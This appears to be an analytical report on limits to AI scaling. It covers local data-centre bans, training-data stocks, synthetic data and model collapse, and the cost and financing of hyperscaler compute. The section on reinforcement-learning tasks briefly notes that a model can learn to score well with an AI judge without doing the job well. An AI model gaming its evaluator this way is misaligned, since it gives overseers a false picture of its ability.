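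Money helps less when every company needs the same equipment. One buyer can outbid another for a place in GE Vernova's turbine queue, but the total supply won't grow until the factories expand. Some delays also have little to do with price. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, stopping at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, nearly 77% of voters supported a ban even though a developer had offered to build a 150 MW gas plant for a data centre next door, so the project wouldn't have needed the grid.

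### The November ballot measures

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for some industrial projects. Other totals are higher because they include votes from earlier in the year. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia, which found that voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided so far in 2026.

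Ohio had 21 of the November measures. According to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), 79% voted to ban large data centres in Sunbury, where Amazon was planning a $2 billion one, and bans passed with 80% in Trenton and 67% in Piqua. Piqua's voters also recalled three city commissioners. These percentages were unofficial when WVXU published them, and county boards had until 24 November to certify the results. The election board's count in Pataskala, 5,418 to 1,941, was also preliminary. The margins are so wide that certification is very unlikely to have changed any of the four results.

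People in both parties opposed data centers because they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution and water. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an opposition group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), but the spending didn't persuade opponents.

Most of the Ohio bans apply to data centres above 25 MW. The New Carlisle data centre is over forty times that size, so the towns with these bans have ruled out anything useful for frontier training. But the towns are small, and most projects that already have permits will go ahead.

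A campaign to put the same 25 MW limit into Ohio's constitution would matter much more if it succeeded, because the state has over 200 projects planned or under construction. The organisers had about 150,000 signatures by mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000 valid ones to get the measure on the 2027 ballot, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026).

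### Texas and the capacity at risk

Texas imposed two pauses on data centres in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a grid connection, and ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped letting those of 75 MW or more switch on. On 21 September, he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, which also blocked on-site power stations. The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, but the grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of that month. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and regulators were due to meet about them on 17 December.

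Abbott has since lost re-election. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents.

AI-related shares fell sharply two days after the elections as investors reacted badly to them. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that potential construction pauses put about 30% of expected US capacity additions in 2028 at risk (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 GW of additions that year, most of it not yet under construction (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, 2026). Thirty per cent of that would be about 19 GW. Data centres due in 2027 are much safer because builders have already started on roughly three quarters of them.

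Capacity "at risk" can still arrive on time. SemiAnalysis checked 21 GW of projects in areas with moratoriums and expected delays to only 2.3 GW, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). Moratoriums usually stop new applications without cancelling old approvals, and short ones often end before a project needs its next permit. If the same share of UBS's 19 GW slipped, about 2 GW would be delayed.

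That is probably too optimistic for Texas, which accounts for nearly 30% of the 2028 additions in SemiAnalysis's forecast. Unlike a town's ban, a statewide pause also covers sites just outside the town's boundary. The firm's September check also left out the Texas permit freeze, which Barkin and colleagues later called the biggest risk to their forecast.

Rystad estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW of data-centre capacity. If pauses continued for another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and the US would have about 170 GW at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a reduction of about 4%. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030, so the present restrictions are unlikely to delay AGI by more than a few months. Permanent bans across several large states would be far more serious.

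### Training across several sites

A company that can't get 6 GW in one place can split the training run between several sites. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and then adjust the model's parameters. Each site keeps a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The sites then exchange their proposed changes, average them and begin the next step from the same parameters.

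Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, but a run of 2e29 FLOP would require campuses to exchange an enormous amount of data. By the rules of thumb for balancing model size against training data, such a run would train a model of about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes to the parameters is about 0.65 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits).

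Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that links of 4 to 20 petabits per second between sites, in line with trends at existing data centres, would support training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. At 4 petabits per second, sending one set of changes takes about 0.16 seconds, so an exchange in both directions takes about a third of a second, plus a few hundredths of a second for the signal to cross the United States. If each batch has 100 million tokens, the run needs 8.2 million steps, and completing them in nine months allows almost three seconds for each. The exchange would fit comfortably within that time, especially as the sites can start sending some results while they calculate the rest.

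Splitting a training run across sites also makes local bans less damaging, because a company can build in whichever towns allow it. The company still needs enough total power and has to pay for the connections.

### The latency limit

Even with unlimited chips and power, a training run can only be so large. Its steps must happen in order, since each starts from the parameters the last one produced, and each takes a minimum time. Data has to pass through the model's layers one after another to produce an output, then back through them to work out how to change the parameters. At each layer, there are short delays while chips start their calculations and exchange results.

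Bigger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. The chips use each batch to estimate which changes would improve the model. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, so doubling its size helps a lot. Beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, the estimate is already good, and adding more text to each step helps little.

Suppose a run lasts T seconds, each step takes at least t seconds, and the largest useful batch has B tokens. The run can then process at most B × T ÷ t tokens. The same rules of thumb put training compute at about 0.3 × tokens², so the limit is roughly:

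Largest run ≈ 0.3 × (B × T ÷ t)²

With batches of 100 million tokens, half a second per step and a run of nine months (2.3 × 10⁷ seconds), the limit is about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The batch size and step time are only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. For example, halving the time per step quadruples the limit.

Epoch AI estimates the ceiling at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP on modern hardware. The low end is 15 times the 2e29 FLOP run it considered feasible by 2030, so power and chips should run short first. But if training runs did reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and kept growing 4x a year, they would reach 3e30 FLOP about two years later. Going further would require faster connections, different network layouts or methods that make larger batches useful.

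## Will training data run out?

A balanced training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, heavily revised in 2024) estimated how much text people have put on the public internet and when AI developers would use it all.

### How much human text there is

The revised estimate starts from Google's search index, which contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

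250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published figure is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because the index could be several times larger than 250 billion pages but probably isn't much smaller. The plausible range is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too poor to train on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of it after removing duplicates. Keeping a fifth would leave about 100 trillion tokens. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, which the paper treats as multiplying the stock by three to five. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the revised paper, puts the resulting "effective" stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

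The largest known datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4x a year. Four more years at that rate would take them to about 330 trillion. The paper combined this trend with a projection based on compute. Its median estimate was that a single training run would use the entire stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032.

The original 2022 version projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than a hand-picked collection of books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Both increases came from findings about how to use existing text, so the estimate could change again as training methods improve.

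### How much text a training run needs

With 20 tokens per parameter and compute of 6 × parameters × tokens, the number of tokens for a balanced run is:

Tokens = √(20 ÷ 6 × compute)

For 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, this gives 41 trillion tokens, or about 14% of the effective stock. For 2e29 FLOP it gives about 820 trillion, nearly three times the stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out at about 5e28 FLOP. If the largest runs have grown 4x a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they will reach that size in late 2028, so the forecast still looks about right in December 2026.

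That assumes balanced runs, but most models that companies release aren't trained that way. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects a lot of use will train a smaller model on more text, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) explains. This is called over-training. Meta over-trained Llama 3 70B by about 10x, using around 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

For the same compute, over-training by 5x requires √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text. A run the size of Grok 4's would then need 91 trillion tokens, and the stock would run out in 2027. Over-training by 100x would require about 410 trillion tokens, more than the effective stock. Epoch AI found that over-training this much could be profitable in some cases, but companies tend to over-train their largest models less because they cost so much to train.

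Many recent models are also sparse, meaning that each token passes through only some of the parameters. Each token therefore takes less processing, and the same amount of compute can cover more text. Suppose a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token and still trains best on 20 tokens for each of its parameters. A run of 5e26 FLOP would then need about 129 trillion tokens, instead of 41 trillion for a dense model. The best ratio for sparse models may be different, but sparsity will probably make data run short sooner.

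Developers can also make the model bigger without adding text. With 300 trillion tokens, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model of 111 trillion parameters, compared with 41 trillion for a balanced run. Epoch AI estimates that this can produce gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before they level off. A shortage of text would therefore make training less efficient well before it stopped progress, and the larger models would be expensive to run.

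### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeating training text harms performance. They compared two models with 8.7 billion parameters each, one trained on 44 billion tokens four times and the other on 178 billion tokens once. The model trained on repeated text had only 0.5% more error.

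They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, then:

Equivalent new tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

Training on the same text four times is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. With 100 trillion usable tokens, a run that needs 820 trillion would have to make about 11 passes. It would process 1,100 trillion tokens, which would take about a third more compute than training once on 820 trillion distinct tokens.

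This formula overestimates the benefit of heavy repetition because it leaves out the harm that extra passes can do. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of passes and with the size of the model relative to its training text.

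They tested the two formulas by training the models that each one recommended. With 500 million different tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the older formula recommended a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. (Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token, so lower is better.)

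The penalty for repeating data may be smaller for frontier models. The 2.2-billion-parameter model had more than four parameters per unique token, whereas a balanced run of 2e29 FLOP on 100 trillion tokens would have only 0.4. But eleven passes is far more than the four that Muennighoff and colleagues found to do almost no harm.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how much a model could learn from a small amount of text with unlimited compute. Their main tests used 200 million tokens. To prevent overfitting, they set weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training, to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match their results. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept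 83% of the benefit of combining them, so the final model needn't take much compute to run.

If a fivefold gain held for 100 trillion tokens, text would not limit a run of 2e29 FLOP. The estimate is for 200 million tokens, though, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as many. The researchers also tested larger amounts of text and predict that the gain will persist, but applying that prediction to 100 trillion tokens is a very long extrapolation. Their method also uses a lot of compute, and frontier developers are short of chips.

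### Images and video

The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI's 2024 study counted each image and each second of video as 22 tokens, for a total of about 440 trillion, similar to the amount of text on the indexed web.

The number of tokens that images provide depends heavily on how a model encodes them. Chameleon-34B, a model trained on both text and images, turns each image into 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the images alone would come to 10 quadrillion tokens, though they would contain no more information. Mainly because of such uncertainties, the study's range for all usable data in 2030 ran from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Data was the most uncertain of the study's four limits.

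It is also unclear how much pictures help a model to reason. Some experiments found that training on speech and text together worked better than training on either alone, but this has been little studied. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI noted that models that could answer difficult written questions did worse than people on simpler visual ones. Video should help AI to operate a computer or a robot, but it is a doubtful substitute for text about law or chemistry.

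### Private and copyrighted text

Social networks and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding all of this to the public web would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Developers could use much less of this data, since rival companies own it, much of it is low quality, and training on private messages would violate users' privacy.

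Copyright affects less text, but that text includes some of the best. Restrictions on books and newspapers would hurt most. Epoch AI argued in 2024 that most people who write online are unlikely to sue, and that large publishers can sell licences instead. OpenAI had already reached agreements with The Atlantic, Time and Vox Media.

American courts have so far given developers a partial victory. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If we assume 100,000 tokens per book, that is 3 cents a token, and 41 trillion tokens would cost $1.2 trillion at that price. A licence should cost much less, because the settlement was compensation for piracy. Still,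 developers couldn't pay book prices for the whole web, and their access to text depends on most of it staying free.

### Can models learn from text that models wrote?

AI can produce any quantity of text, and OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But O'Brien reports in *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, doubted that feeding a model a quadrillion tokens of synthetic text was the best way to train it, saying this "seems inefficient".

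A more serious worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse with each generation. Suppose a fact appears once in a million tokens. A model that writes a million tokens has about a 37% chance of leaving the fact out, even if it has learned the frequencies perfectly. If it does leave it out, the next model, trained only on that output, can't learn it. Rare knowledge disappears first, and errors build up in what remains.

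*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can get worse when trained on the output of earlier models. The researchers used a small language model and a set of Wikipedia articles, and trained each generation on text from the one before. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles, but the model got only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of the originals each time.

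Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody would throw away the human text. When they added each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data, the collapse didn't happen. The two results are compatible, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that a little original text prevents most of the damage. The two groups disagree mainly about which experiment is more realistic. Developers can keep old copies of the web, which supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues. But text written since about 2023 is mixed with AI output, so purely human text about recent events is getting harder to collect.

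Developers also choose their synthetic text more carefully than the researchers did in either experiment. They commonly have a model rewrite existing documents, for example by turning a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still works when no better model is available to do the rewriting, as is the case for a company building the world's best model.

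In one experiment, researchers trained a model once on 5 billion tokens of web text. They taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, then had it rewrite all the web text. They trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters, the new model did better than the best one trained on the originals alone. The rewrites helped more as compute increased, and for the largest model their best share of the training text rose from 13% to 71%.

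Rewriting text takes extra compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and rewriting takes another 4 if the rewriting model is the same size as the model being trained. A mixture with 71% rewrites takes 6 + 0.71 × 4 ≈ 8.8 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 47% more than the same amount of ordinary text.

It isn't certain that training on paraphrased text will work for much larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projected that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues found that it still helped a 22-billion-parameter model, but in that test they had plenty of natural text and the paraphrases came from a model trained with ten times as much compute. Paraphrasing also helped less when they started from a better collection of web text. Even so, there is now considerable evidence against the idea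 that synthetic text is necessarily harmful.

### From a shortage of text to a shortage of tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. People only have to supply the problem and a way to check the answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens while training on them, or roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human-made one.

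As developers put more of their compute into this kind of training, they depend less on the stock of text and more on the supply of good problems. A problem is useful only if the model solves it on some attempts and fails on others, because otherwise the results don't show which approach is better. As models improve, they start solving old problems every time, so developers have to keep making harder ones.

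The cost depends mostly on how much skilled work goes into each task. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends two days writing a programming task and its tests, the task costs $1,600. A million of them would cost $1.6 billion, about 3% of the expected cost of the Colossus 2 data centre. If each task were meant to teach a month's work and took a month to prepare, it would cost about $16,000, and a million would cost $16 billion. These figures are only illustrative, and AI can increasingly help to write the tasks, but the cost is likely to rise as developers train models to do longer projects.

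The supply of training data is best in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a proof or run a test. An automatic check for good legal advice, a well-run team or a promising research idea is much harder to write. Another model can judge the answers, which is often easier than producing them. But Epoch AI warned in its 2024 study that with an imperfect judge, the quality of the training data may stop improving however much compute a developer uses. The model being trained can also learn to get high scores from the judge without doing the job well.

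Forecasters who expect AGI soon can reply that skills may carry over between fields. A model that learns to plan, notice its mistakes and try again while programming may do the same in a field with no automatic checks. Villalobos and colleagues thought it unclear whether the success of synthetic data in mathematics and games would extend to fields without such checks, though the progress on messier tasks that Todd describes is some evidence that it does. If skills carry over well, developers already have enough suitable problems to keep training models for years; otherwise, someone will have to build tasks for one profession after another.

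Some tasks also need results from the physical world. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depended on a database of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. Similar data for other molecules requires laboratories and specialists. More chips won't make a cell culture grow faster or a clinical trial finish sooner, so AI that has to learn from such results can't learn faster than the experiments produce them.

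## Do revenues cover the cost of the compute?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, buy much of the world's AI hardware. Together these companies, often called hyperscalers, plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites.

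### Capex and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in. Free cash flow is what remains after capex.

| Company | Capex plan for 2026 | Capex, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $77.3 billion | about −$35 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
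| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Three of the four spent more on capex than their operations generated in cash. Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.8 billion, slightly less than its capex. Alphabet's was $42.3 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), and would have been $5.2 billion higher without a European fine. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months and an outflow of $42.4 billion after capex. The investment bank Jefferies puts Amazon's outflow for the September quarter alone at $35 billion, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported, which implies operating cash flow of about $42 billion.

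Microsoft had cash left over, partly because it spent about $5 billion less than planned. It blamed other companies for delivering data-centre capacity late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Alphabet may also miss its spending target for the year. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that it would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter. Its quarterly record so far is $51.4 billion.

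A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable. All four companies are, because their accounts spread the cost of a chip over several years. They can also cover a cash shortfall for some time by drawing on savings, borrowing and issuing shares. Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover seven years of outflows at that quarter's rate. But some of the profits depend on AI companies staying valuable. Amazon's $62.6 billion profit in the June quarter included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its stake in Anthropic.

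The first official capex figures for 2027 are due in late January. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), and Alphabet also plans a significant increase. Forecasts for the four companies' combined capex range from $935 billion, in a note by the broker JM Financial that NDTV Profit summarised, to Jefferies's $1.04 trillion. These would be increases of 28% and 42% from 2026. The lower forecast is only 12% above the annual rate implied by the September quarter, when the four spent $209 billion.

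If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.7x a year, those budgets would buy 2.2 to 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. That is slightly below the growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024, and expensive memory could reduce it further. So even if the hyperscalers spend as much as analysts expect, growth in compute will probably slow a little in 2027.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

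OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Exame (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion, including the cost of paying staff in shares. It has reserved about $750 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others. For illustration, spreading that evenly over eight years would come to about $94 billion a year, or about 2.7 times its expected revenue for 2026.

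Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company's run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A quarter at that rate would bring in about $16 billion, so Anthropic was losing only a few cents on each dollar of sales. A frontier lab can therefore come close to covering its costs, although Anthropic's costs will rise as it takes on more data centres.

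Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. In late September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion. In early December, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). That was almost 20% below the company's fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of roughly $62 billion. If both reports measured the same thing, OpenAI would have passed its target before the quarter began, and its run rate would then have fallen by about $20 billion in two months.

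OpenAI's figures fit the lower number much better. The company says its run rate grew more than 70% in the third quarter. If it had ended September at $70 billion, it would have started July at about $41 billion and taken in about $14 billion that quarter. Even with no further growth, it would take in another $17.5 billion in the fourth quarter. That would leave less than $4 billion of the year's expected $35 billion for the first half, far too little for a company whose run rate had reached $41 billion by the end of June.

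A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September would leave about $13 billion for the first half, which is plausible. The $70 billion figure may have included signed contracts that hadn't started yet, or sales through partners before the partners took their share. It may also have been wrong. The forecast of $35 billion could be out of date, but $50 billion is the safer figure.

OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 is very ambitious from that starting point. With steady percentage growth, its run rate would have to rise from $50 billion to about $190 billion by December.

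### What one gigawatt has to earn

Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year earlier, according to Cailian Press's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Applying that share to one gigawatt gives $28.5 billion for chips and other short-lived equipment, and $9.5 billion for the building and its power systems. The yearly cost is:

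Chips ÷ chip life + building ÷ building life + power + interest

Suppose the building lasts 20 years and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. With cooling, the site draws 1.2 GW and uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. If the owner pays off the purchase price gradually, about half of it is outstanding on average, so interest at 8% averages $1.5 billion a year. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, recently had to offer lenders close to that rate. Amazon or Microsoft would pay less.

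Chips last three years: 9.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.5 ≈ $12.1 billion a year

Chips last six years: 4.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.5 ≈ $7.4 billion a year

The site has to earn that much to break even, not counting staff and repairs. If an AI company uses only half of the gigawatt to serve customers, those customers still have to pay for the whole gigawatt.

The same arithmetic can roughly test the cloud business. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet plan about $590 billion of capex in 2026, which would buy 15.5 GW at this price. To cover it, they would need extra revenue of $115 billion a year if chips last six years, or $188 billion if they last three. Their combined cloud revenue in the September quarter was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate, which is enough only if chips last the full six years.

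This comparison is rough and could err in either direction. Some of the new revenue has nothing to do with AI, and cloud companies have other costs to cover. But some of the capital spending pays for warehouses or the companies' own products, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 won't earn anything until 2027.

### How long chips keep their value

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of servers over five or six years, even though Nvidia releases much better chips every year or two. He estimated that this would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers use its chips for four to six years and that chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers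 from six years to five because AI was developing so fast, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half.

A chip can keep working for six years and still lose most of its value in three. Suppose new chips are plentiful and deliver 1.7 times as much computing per dollar each year. The owner of an old chip then has to cut its rental price by about 41% a year to compete. Over six years, one gigawatt costs about $44 billion, so in its first year it has to earn:

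$44 billion ÷ (1 + 1/1.7 + 1/1.7² + … + 1/1.7⁵) ≈ $19 billion

About 83% of the revenue arrives in the first three years. The site earns only $1.3 billion in the sixth year, but that is still twice its electricity bill, so the owner has good reason to keep it running. The same calculation for chips that last three years also gives about $19 billion for the first year, because the later years add so little revenue. If prices fall this fast, Burry is right about the economics even if Nvidia is right that the chips stay in use.

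Prices for older chips fall more slowly during a shortage, because customers who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. The shortage that limits AI's growth also protects companies that have already bought chips. These companies would lose most if chip production caught up with demand, or if demand fell.

### What a lab short of cash can cut

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $2 billion went to serving users and about $5 billion to research and training. It estimated that final training runs made up less than half of the research and training spending. The share spent on serving users has probably grown since then, because sales have grown so much.

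A company that needed to cut costs would rather reduce service to free users than to paying customers, who provide its revenue. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million pay. It could give the rest smaller models, stricter limits or more advertising, but it might lose future subscribers to Google.

A company can postpone a large training run and keep selling its existing model, but a rival may soon offer a better one. Experiments are the easiest use of compute to cut because customers won't notice for months. Suppose a lab uses half of its compute to serve users, 40% for experiments and 10% for final training. If it has to give up a quarter of its compute and takes it all from experiments, they fall from 40% to 15% of the original total, a drop of more than 60%. Even a modest shortage of money could therefore slow the search for better algorithms considerably.

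A company that has signed a long contract for a data centre saves nothing by leaving it idle, unless it can renegotiate or rent the capacity to someone else. OpenAI's $750 billion of reservations could therefore keep its researchers well supplied with chips even when the company is short of cash, as long as it can keep paying.

### How solid is the demand?

Cloud revenue is growing quickly at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In the September quarter, sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS) rose 39% to $46 billion, which Amazon reported was AWS's fastest growth in nearly five years. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion, so Google isn't selling at a loss to achieve this growth.

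Customers have also committed to spending much more. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* lists $677 billion of contracted future revenue from business customers, up 73% in a year, and Google Cloud has $561 billion, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) quotes Jassy telling investors that "customers are gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installs capacity. He expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He has an obvious interest in optimism, but chipmakers and power companies also say they can't meet demand.

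But some of the largest customers lose money and may not be able to pay what they have agreed to. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's sales, up from about 7% in the year to June, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft*. By the estimate above, OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so it was paying Microsoft roughly as much as it earned and relying on investors for most of its other costs.

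If OpenAI also accounted for 7% of Microsoft's sales in the September quarter of 2025, its extra payments explain nearly a third of Microsoft's growth since then, and other customers account for the rest. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* finds that new commitments at Amazon come from a wide mix of customers. But AI still brings in much less than Amazon spends on it. By July its AI cloud business had passed a run rate of $25 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). By the gigawatt calculation, that covers the yearly cost of two to three and a half gigawatts, while Amazon's 2026 capital spending could buy nearly six more.

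AI can also pay for itself without any cloud customers. Meta, whose revenue grew 26% in a year, credits AI with better recommendations and more effective advertising. The effect is less clear at Google, where growth in search advertising slowed to 12%. Google's chief business officer attributed the slowdown to people using AI Mode, a chatbot version of search where the company is still experimenting with advertisements. If AI reduces search revenue before it earns enough to make up the loss, Alphabet will have less of its own money to spend on data centres.

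The evidence suggests that demand is real and widespread, but that revenue is not yet high enough to justify the present rate of building if chips lose their value quickly. OpenAI is the largest single risk. If its customers moved to Anthropic, cloud companies could rent much of the same capacity to Anthropic, and total compute might hardly change. Cloud companies would find it much harder to replace OpenAI as a customer if businesses in general decided that AI wasn't worth its price.

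## Where does the rest of the money come from, and could it stop?

In the September quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $46 billion more on capex than their operations brought in. They can cover that gap from savings, loans or new shares. Other companies depend on outside money for most of what they build. CoreWeave is the largest listed neocloud, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on property and equipment while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. OpenAI also needs investors because its payments to Microsoft alone are about as much as it earns.

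### Bonds

Hyperscalers borrow from many investors at once by selling bonds, which pay fixed interest and are repaid on a set date. They sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026). J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects them and Oracle, another cloud company, to invest about $5.5 trillion in AI by 2030, including $2.1 trillion from bonds that rating agencies consider fairly safe (*CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*).

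Meta raised $30 billion in a single bond sale. At 5.5%, roughly the return investors wanted from Amazon in early December, the interest would be $1.65 billion a year. Meta's operations bring in that much cash in about five days. Meta has to pay the interest whether or not its data centres make money, but it can use its advertising revenue to do so.

### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

Meta raised another $27 billion for Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, through a separate company it set up with the private lender Blue Owl Capital. In such a deal, the separate company borrows the money and owns the site, and the tenant's rent covers the debt. The company is called an off-balance-sheet vehicle because its borrowing doesn't appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet.

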